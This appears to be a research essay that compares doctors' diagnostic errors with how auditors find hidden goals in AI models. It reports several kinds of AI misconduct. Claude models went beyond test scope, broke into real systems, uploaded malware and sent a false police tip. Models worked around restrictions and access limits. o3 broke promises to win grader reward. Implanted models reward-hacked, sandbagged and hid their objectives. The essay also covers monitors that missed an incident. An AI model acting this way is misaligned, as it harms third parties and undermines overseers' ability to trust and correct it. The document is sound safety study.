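The assistant appeared to make doctors 7.7 percentage points less accurate in the easiest quarter of cases and 43.9 points more accurate in the hardest quarter. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers judged a case's difficulty by how well doctors without the assistant did on it in the same study, and there were only about three such doctors per case. If those three happened to be lucky, the case counted as easy, and the doctors with the assistant would tend to look worse by comparison. Bad luck would have the opposite effect in cases counted as hard.

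### When the model is wrong

People sometimes accept a computer's suggestion despite contradictory information, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial of this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

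Doctors offered the model's unaltered recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for doctors offered flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. If the errors did not lower accuracy in the other three cases, they must have lowered it by about 29 percentage points in the affected ones. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group used it. Because every doctor had access to recommendations, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

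The errors in the Spanish study were the assistant's own, and its main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time. The assistant also ran in the background for doctors who couldn't see its suggestions, and they made the same mistake 40% of the time. Much of the agreement was therefore probably due to doctors independently reaching the same wrong diagnosis, rather than copying the assistant. The difference of about 17 percentage points was not statistically significant.

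*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists saw only one suggestion for each image. A list might do less harm because it gives the doctor alternatives to compare with the wrong answer.

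Doctors may rely less on a model in everyday work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably distinguish these specialists' notes from those of specialists who had worked without the chatbot, and found no significant differences in diagnoses or tests ordered. This suggests that the specialists were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong one.

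### Do models fix on early information too?

A model that supplies the list could have the same weaknesses as the doctor it is meant to help. Cusacovich and colleagues cite earlier research in which cognitive biases affected language models' answers to medical questions. Their own assistant also depended on the doctor's questions, because its only input was the consultation. If the doctor asked only about heart disease, the assistant would have no information about other possible causes.

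This makes the assistant's mistakes hard to interpret. When the assistant and a doctor who couldn't see its suggestions made the same error, the assistant might have anchored, giving the crucial answer too little weight because it already favoured another disease. But the doctor might have failed to ask the crucial question, or the case might have been misleading, and neither of those would be anchoring by the assistant.

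Researchers can separate these explanations by giving a model a fixed set of findings and changing only their order, much as Nurek and colleagues did with family doctors. If the findings are the same, a different final diagnosis can't come from failing to ask a question. Models are also easier to test this way than doctors, because a doctor will remember a case, while a model can start afresh in a new conversation. Researchers can therefore repeat the same case in many orders. They would need to run each order several times, because a model can give different answers to identical questions.

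## How do auditors of AI models arrive at their hypotheses?

Auditors of AI models take many of their hypotheses from whatever their first prompts and tools turn up. When researchers test AI auditors on models with a known hidden behaviour, the auditors often settle on an early idea, or finish with a list of guesses that leaves out the right one. But the tests mostly score an auditor's final answer, so they rarely show when each hypothesis first came up or which ones the auditor dropped.

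### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal or habit into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) to check how much audits miss. An ordinary audit can't show this, because nobody has a list of the model's real faults to compare with the findings.

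The model in their game had a reward-hacking objective, meaning it pursued high scores in ways its developers would not want, and they had trained it to hide this objective. Four human teams investigated it, and three detected the objective, according to the summary by Sheshadri and colleagues.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. More games would narrow the interval. However, a team that has learned the answer can't play again, and skilled auditors are hard to recruit in large numbers.

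### One agent or many

An AI auditor can play the same auditing game many times, starting afresh each time. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an investigator agent that played the game. The agent could chat with the audited model, search its training data and examine its internal activity.

In one example, the agent's method looks much like the doctors'. Something in a model's internal activity suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent checked and found that it did.

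The agent won the game in 13% of single runs. The researchers report that it struggled with "fixating on early hypotheses", which could mean that it stopped considering alternatives, gave too little weight to contrary evidence, or both. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%.

Pooling can work even if no single agent becomes less fixated, because each new run may start with a different idea. If each run has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four separate runs will succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. So if the pool contained ten or more agents, and they did as well as agents working alone, the step that combined their findings often missed a right answer that one of them had found, which would be a failure to weigh hypotheses rather than to generate them.

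Three of the four human teams succeeded, against 42% for the pooled agents, but this is weak evidence that people are better auditors. If each human team had a 42% chance, three or more of the four would still succeed about one time in five. The evidence that a human team beats a single agent is much stronger, since at the single agent's 13%, three or more would succeed less than one time in a hundred. Anthropic's researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its scores may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model. Some of its failures had little to do with hypotheses; over a long investigation, for example, it had trouble keeping track of what it had already done.

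The same project suggests that these agents are better at testing a hypothesis than at finding one. When a researcher named a behaviour, another of Anthropic's agents built a test for it, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The 88% and the 13% come from different tasks, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the difference in ability.

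Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. It did this by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review, so that person did part of the work of forming a hypothesis.

### Ten guesses at a hidden behaviour

The game involved only one hidden goal, so it can't show which kinds of goal are hard to find. To cover more, Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench around 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. They trained each behaviour into a model in four ways, which made 56 models. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained half of each group weakly against confessing, and the other half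 more strongly.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each audited model with each set of tools.

The agent can make ten guesses and gets full credit if the right behaviour is anywhere among them, so this mainly tests whether the agent comes up with that behaviour. When it could only chat, the agent failed in 64.5% of runs, meaning the behaviour was not on its final list. In some of these runs, it may have come up with the behaviour but dropped it when cutting its findings down to ten.

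| What the agent had besides chat | Runs with the right behaviour among ten guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three simple prompting tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same tools, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three prompting tools let the agent choose the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text. None helped when the agent operated them itself, but they helped a good deal when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

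One reason is that the agent made little use of the tools. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, much as junior doctors with access to Isabel seldom opened it. When the agent could choose the model's first words, it often picked words the model would probably have used anyway. With the second model, the agent didn't have to decide where to look. But this version of the tools also supplied more examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity.

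The best result also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Using text completion with varied prompts, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. This may be because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour can produce similar text when asked to continue a document. The agent can then read a description of the behaviour instead of inferring it from what the model does.

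Models that had learned from demonstrations were harder to audit. When they had also received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group of models. On these hardest models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Varied prompts helped most where the training had left written descriptions that they could bring out, so they are not a general remedy for a missing hypothesis.

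This may also explain an apparent disagreement between results on tools that examine a model's internal activity. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, these tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. In AuditBench, the tools did worse than the best prompting tools, and on average they helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training. AuditBench took the idea of training on documents from the 2025 game, so the game's model may have been one of the easier kind.

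### Does better evidence lead to better hypotheses?

Auditors sometimes get their hypotheses from tools that examine a model's internal activity. In one case, a model had been given an implanted scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one version of this model, an auditing agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. It found it in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. Some features concerned AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed.

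Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor could chat with it for a long time without seeing anything odd, because auditors have no obvious reason to claim to work for Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version of the model. In both cases the tool gave the agent a topic it probably would not have thought of, which the agent then investigated with ordinary questions.

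In other cases the agent had the evidence and still missed the behaviour. For the model that wrote code to pass the tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent never gave the model an impossible problem to see whether the model would fake a solution.

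A different model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier conversations described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The two are easy to confuse, and sycophancy is a much better-known fault in language models. The eight participants who chose the familiar kind of aortic stenosis made a similar mistake, though it isn't clear whether the agent ever considered rising enthusiasm as a separate possibility.

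Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that generating the right hypothesis from many possibilities is hard, even though checking whether evidence fits a hypothesis is easy. They think good tools may lead to good results more often as agents become more capable. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a current auditor may miss the same clues less often than it did.

### Hypotheses borrowed from a tool

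The result with Petri is the clearest evidence about where an agent's ideas come from. According to Anthropic, Petri turns each seed instruction into a simulated situation, runs the model in it and picks out the most interesting transcripts. Whoever writes the seeds therefore decides much of what Petri looks for. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's 106 default seeds, which mostly offer the model opportunities for serious sabotage, and gave the agent the 50 transcripts that Petri rated most concerning or bizarre.

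Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs with summaries, the agent used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Agents without Petri almost never raised that idea.

Petri's results made the agent more accurate on some behaviours and less accurate on others. With them, the agent identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Since the agent and the models were the same with and without Petri, the material the agent read early on probably caused the change. Petri's results helped when they contained the right clue, and otherwise drew the agent away from questions that would have revealed the behaviour.

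The honesty tool did more damage because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

### What implanted behaviours leave out

Researchers have to think of a behaviour before they can implant it, so a benchmark of implanted behaviours can't include a goal that nobody in the field has considered. It can show that auditors miss things their colleagues have thought of. But if AuditBench's designers and a future auditor overlook the same kind of goal, the auditor's score won't show this, even if it is high.

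Implanted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to implant them changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while a fault that arises during ordinary training might be spread more widely. On the other hand, their models may have had quirks from earlier training that nobody implanted, and an agent that found one would get no credit.

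Some behaviours are hard to find even when researchers have planted them. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a game about sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), auditors who could only question the models could not tell which ones were sandbagging.

Auditors in most of these tests also know there is something to find. All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, so an agent has good reason to keep looking and loses nothing by adding a ninth and tenth guess. A real auditor has to decide whether the model has a hidden behaviour at all, and wrong guesses waste time or cast suspicion on a harmless model.

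Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, made their test more realistic by including two harmless models alongside three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The agent working alone found only one of the three. Five models make a small test, but someone deciding by coin toss would get all five right only once in 32 attempts. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, however, so the result shows that this kind of audit can catch a fairly obvious problem.

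### Investigations that start from an incident

Some recent audits began because a model had already done something wrong. The auditors in these cases know that a problem exists, but nobody can tell them afterwards whether their hypothesis was right.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic, which developed the model, examined one of the nine transcripts in depth and also looked at the other eight. The institute published its own report on the same day.

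An investigator's assumptions also determine which records are searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-assisted search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But it missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

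Here the investigators had the right hypothesis, since they were looking for this kind of break-in, but they were wrong about where it could have happened. Reading the first set of transcripts more carefully would not have corrected that. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with security. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious, but it still depended on the first scan, which set aside 98% of the transcripts.

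*How good are slop-vestigators?* (September 2026) tests AI investigators on an incident in which a large group of OpenAI agents colluded through a message board on a wiki. People had already investigated the incident, and the best models reproduced up to 51% of their findings, doing better with more time. Because the models were scored against those findings, they would get no credit for discovering something people had missed.

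OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from a company's internal use of its own AI. The difference remained when the researchers altered the data so that the agents seemed to be Anthropic's, so favouritism towards OpenAI can't easily explain all of it. These models may seldom generate the internal-use hypothesis, or may generate it but rate it unlikely. Either way, if all copies of a model tend to leave out a hypothesis, running many of them might not produce it. Using models from different companies would be a better precaution.

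### METR's reviews of Anthropic's audits

In March 2026, METR, an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. It pointed to misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour in general and is of a kind the company doesn't know about. Only one of the four supporting arguments rests on the alignment assessment. The others rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and the way the company trained the current models. This approach is sensible because auditors can't test for a fault nobody has hypothesised, but they can estimate how often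 such faults arise. The overall conclusion is stronger than any of the four arguments could support alone, which makes sense only if the arguments are at least partly independent. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several of the arguments at once.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report.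 Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's checks.

METR's doubt matters because a clean audit is weak evidence if a misaligned model would probably pass too. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a serious hidden fault, and a sound model passes the audit 95% of the time. A clean result lowers the suspicion only to about 8% if a faulty model would pass 70% of the time, but to about 1% if a faulty model would pass just 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the pass rate for faults that arise on their own. Tests with implanted behaviours are the nearest substitute, and in AuditBench the pass rate varied widely with how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

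## Which diagnostic failures should auditors of model goals expect?

Auditors should expect most of the failures that affect doctors, above all drawing their first hypotheses from famous cases. Because auditors know less than doctors about what they might find, they will probably have more trouble thinking of the right explanation. Testing it will probably be easier for them, since they can experiment much more freely.

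### How far the comparison holds

Auditors have only partial lists of what can go wrong, whereas a heart specialist who suspects one kind of narrowed valve can look up the others in a reference book. AuditBench covers 14 behaviours that its designers chose. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives examples such as altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These examples are more like symptoms than diseases, because several different goals could lead a model to do any of them.

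Auditors also have to guess how common each goal is, whereas doctors can often look up roughly how common a disease is. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely from a model that seeks high grades as from one that doesn't. If 1% of similar models seek high grades, the result raises the probability that this one does to about 9%. If 20% do, the probability rises to about 71%.

Auditors learn of their mistakes mainly when a model causes trouble, whereas doctors sometimes learn of theirs from a later test or an autopsy. In its September 2026 assessment of the break-ins by Claude models, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its audits before release. If a model has a bad goal but no occasion to act on it, its auditors may never find out.

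A model may have a goal only to some degree, or only on some tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that act on their beliefs about what a grader, the process that scores their answers, will reward. It treats this reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the task. A model might try to please users in ordinary conversation and think about graders when it writes code. An auditor who insisted on a single diagnosis would then be wrong about part of what the model does.

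Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A patient can hide heavy drinking from a doctor, but a blood test may still reveal it. Auditors, by contrast, rely mostly on behaviour, which the model can change. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that recognised a test for reward-seeking and decided to side with users because graders would reward that.

Auditors have a great advantage over doctors because they can copy a model and rerun it from any point in a recorded conversation with one detail changed. Anthropic did something similar after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, during a security exercise. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated.

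Researchers reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the added evidence, so believing it was in a simulation can't fully explain its behavior. Only an explicit statement that a server was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the software by its original route.

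When auditors rerun a model from part of a transcript, their edits may make the transcript look unnatural, and the model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour.

Auditors can also work in separate teams and, unlike doctors, don't have a patient who may get sicker while they think, but they do have deadlines. Anthropic says it limited its first analysis of the break-ins to disclose them quickly. It has since agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

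### What auditors are likely to get wrong

The forecasts below are rough judgements, not measurements. "Confidence" means confidence that the failure will be common in audits of real models.

| Failure | Risk compared with doctors | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list drawn from well-known examples | Higher | Scored audits, real incidents and medicine | High |
| Stopping after one alarming behaviour | Unclear | Medicine only | Low |
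| Failing to recall a known rival | Similar | One scored case, one real audit and medicine | Moderate |
| Reading ambiguous transcripts as support | Higher | Tests of monitors and audited models, and medicine | Moderate |
| Asking only what the favoured goal predicts | Lower, if auditors rerun cases | Scored audits and medicine | Moderate |
| Hindsight in reviews | Similar, but easier to prevent | Medicine only | Fairly high |

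People imagining how a model could go wrong tend to think of cases they have read about. Doctors do this too, but they also see many ordinary patients, while auditors draw on the same few publicised incidents and experiments. The 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the safety report that Anthropic published with the model), quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes tests built around three extreme scenarios, including attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the model submitted a false tip about a murder through a form on a police website.

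Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a search of transcripts from recent tests of unreleased models for cases where a model had broken out of its test environment or used mistakes in how that environment was set up. This kind of search would probably have missed the false tip, which came from a released model using an ordinary web page. Anthropic has since added tests that recreate the break-ins. These are sensible, but they also mean that auditors' next first list of hypotheses will contain the last incidents, much as the Welsh doctors more often listed diseases they had seen before. The strongest evidence from scored audits is that agents given Petri's results tested the ideas those results suggested.

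An auditor who finds one alarming behaviour could miss another, as radiologists sometimes miss a second abnormality after finding the first. The risk is greater if everyone then turns to explaining the first behaviour. But an AI agent can keep searching for a fixed time whatever it finds, and a second team can start without being told about the discovery. AuditBench can't measure how often auditors stop too soon, because each of its models has only one implanted behaviour. In the one real case with a clear record, Anthropic greatly widened its search after finding a fourth break-in.

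There is more evidence that auditors overlook explanations they already know. In July 2026, Anthropic called the break-ins closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards.

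The better explanation was therefore already known in July, but the investigators published without it. They may not have thought of it, or they may have considered it and given it too little weight. The AuditBench agent that mistook rising enthusiasm for sycophancy made a similar error.

Ambiguous evidence may mislead auditors more than doctors, because a transcript contains a lot of text and most of it fits several goals. One of Anthropic's tools describes a model's internal activity in sentences. For some of Mythos 5's answers, it produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic notes that the tool may simply have described that text, and treats the result as weak evidence. An auditor who already suspected the model of deceiving itself could take the same descriptions as confirmation.

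AI auditors may be prone to the same distortion as doctors. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. The original model had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model often didn't address the question.

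Part of the gap is also reasonable, because the testers had told the model that everything was simulated. Someone who is 99% sure they are in a simulation, and then sees a result ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, should still be about 91% sure. After three such results, if they are independent, they should be only about 9% sure. Mythos 5 saw far more than three signs that the internet was real, so it seems to have adjusted much too little.

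Anthropic also tested the monitors that watch for misbehaviour. Some new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the suggestion in that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Medical students similarly accepted a diagnosis when researchers suggested one.

Auditors can more easily avoid asking only about what their favoured hypothesis predicts, because an extra question takes little effort. In another of the break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Investigators who suspected that the model believed it was in a simulation would ask whether it knew the company was real. It answered yes 89% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often it acted against the company's site (69% of reruns before and 67% after). An investigator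 who stopped there might conclude that the model didn't care whom it harmed.

Anthropic's most useful question, about permission, came from a different hypothesis. The model said 75% of the time that it was authorised. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A stronger note from the operator cut it to zero.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. When the investigators asked Opus 4.7 who exactly had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. It may have believed this all along, or the pointed question may have prompted the answer.

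Hindsight is a problem whenever reviewers know how an incident ended, and they nearly always do. These reviewers are much like the people who reviewed doctors' reasoning, so the medical evidence should apply fairly directly. But auditors can ask a fresh copy of the model, which doesn't know the outcome, to judge the evidence. They can also check whether the outcome was typical by rerunning the model. In a third break-in, an internal research model stopped attacking a system when it recognised a real company's name. A reviewer who read only that transcript might praise the model's restraint, but when researchers reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

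### Why did Claude send a false tip?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms when they should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these behaviours much less severe than the break-ins.

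The false tip is a useful case because the instructions are partly public. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but didn't forbid filling in and sending a form. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named there, although the page gave no description.

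At least four explanations deserve a place on the first list:

- The model misread its instructions, or the instructions had a gap, and it thought the action was allowed.
- It believed that the website was part of a simulation and that nobody would read the tip.
- It was too persistent, and kept trying to finish a task when it should have stopped.
- It was seeking reward, and expected a grader to give it credit for a completed task.

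Anthropic favours persistence as the explanation for most of the cases. By this it means that Claude, when it can't complete a task as given, "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune. That fits the paid data and the link shorteners well, but it fits the false tip less well, because nothing was blocking the model and it could have chosen a different example task. "Persistence" also describes what happened more than it explains it, which is Norman's complaint about "premature closure". It becomes an explanation if it predicts something new, such as fewer workarounds when the model can finish the task within the rules.

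A gap in the instructions fits the tip better. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the target, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It is also plausible that the model believed it was in a simulation, since Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested when given extreme scenarios. But those scenarios were much more dramatic than a web form.

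Reward-seeking could explain every case, so auditors should be cautious about it, because it would be hard to find a case that counted against it. More than one explanation can also be true. A wish to finish the task would explain why a model keeps going, while a belief that nothing is real would explain why it doesn't hold back. The first list may still be incomplete. The model might just have a habit of filling any form with plausible text, as programmers do when they test a website.

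The table shows what each explanation predicts if researchers change one thing and rerun a case in which the model worked around a restriction.

| Change | Misread instructions | Belief in a simulation | Persistence | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the action in plain words | Stops | May continue | May continue | Stops if it expects the grader to check |
| Show that the website is real | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
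| Make the task possible within the rules | May continue | May continue | Stops | Stops |
| Teach the model that the grader rewards stopping but its developers want the task finished | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |

The predictions are simplified, and even the simplest test can mislead. In the September assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 with a reminder to leave alone any system that its task didn't name. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An auditor who tried only one placement might blame unclear instructions if the reminder came last, or persistence if it came earlier.

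Letting a model quit without penalty can also help explain its behavior, but it doesn't distinguish between all the possible explanations. Anthropic reran the internal research model from the point where its target had disappeared and told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model always gave up within four turns, which suggests that it wasn't determined to finish no matter what. However, a reward-seeking model would also have less reason to continue if quitting carried no penalty.

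### A test that separates two goals

Persistence and reward-seeking are hard to tell apart because both usually lead a model to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a way to separate reward-seeking from other goals by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained a copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that describe what the grader rewards. The documents never show a model acting on this information, so the copy has no such behavior to imitate.

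Changing one of a model's beliefs isn't enough to identify its goal. A model that adopts a style of code after learning that the grader likes it may be seeking reward, or may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers ran into this problem when they tested models they had trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

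They therefore gave each copy two conflicting beliefs. One copy learns that the grader wants a behaviour and the developers want the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of the behaviour when only the grader wants it − rate when only the developers want it

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows its developers, and zero if it behaves the same way whatever anyone wants.

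The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished | Gap |
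|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version almost stopped breaking its promise when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, whereas a merely persistent model would have kept breaking it. Before learning any of these beliefs, the late version broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, and an auditor who saw only that could easily have called it persistence. The early version's smaller gap leaves more room for other explanations. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

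The method also worked on the models with known goals, except for the one trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think that its training had not fully worked, which is plausible, but an auditor of a model with unknown goals couldn't explain the result that way. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero might mean only that the model hadn't absorbed the beliefs.

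To test for reward-seeking in the October cases, researchers could teach one copy of Claude that graders reward getting the data and that Anthropic wants it to stop at a paywall, and teach another copy the reverse. They would have to use an imitation website to avoid bothering a real one. If the model noticed the imitation, it might act as it did because it believed nothing was real, which is one of the explanations researchers need to distinguish from reward-seeking. Outside auditors would also need permission to train copies of the model.

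### Remedies that should carry over

Having investigators list possible explanations independently looks the most promising. Several people or AI agents would each read the same short description of a model's behaviour and write their list before discussing it or seeing the full transcript. In the 2025 auditing game, pooling findings from many agents' whole investigations greatly improved results, but the benefit of pooling only these first lists is untested. The group should mix models from different companies and include people who don't work on AI safety.

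Auditors could also build competitor sets for goals. The set for "works around a restriction", for example, would list the four explanations for the October cases and the result that would count against each. It should also record which explanations each test can't tell apart, so that nobody treats a successful offer to quit as proof of persistence. Højmark and colleagues used a small set of this kind when they compared the grader with users and developers. They warn that something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence a model more than the grader does.

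Nobody has tested competitor sets as an aid to auditors, and the medical trials suggest that an incomplete set could make auditors overconfident. Students given a checklist that lacked the right diagnosis became more confident than students with no help, but no more accurate. A set of goals would need an explicit open entry for explanations that nobody has thought of, and regular additions from real incidents.

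Giving auditors suggestions before they read the evidence might also help, since family doctors did slightly better when they were given a list of possible diagnoses early. In the closest evidence from audits, Petri's summaries helped the AuditBench agent find some behaviours but drew it away from others. Those summaries combined suggestions with alarming transcripts, so a plain list in random order might do less harm, though nobody knows whether it would help auditors find more.

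If investigators all read the same suggestions early on, their lists are also no longer independent. Asking them to write their own lists first would keep the lists independent, but doctors who had already written down a diagnosis gained little from seeing a list of suggestions afterwards. An audit team could instead show the suggestions to half of its investigators at the start and withhold them from the other half until both halves have finished.
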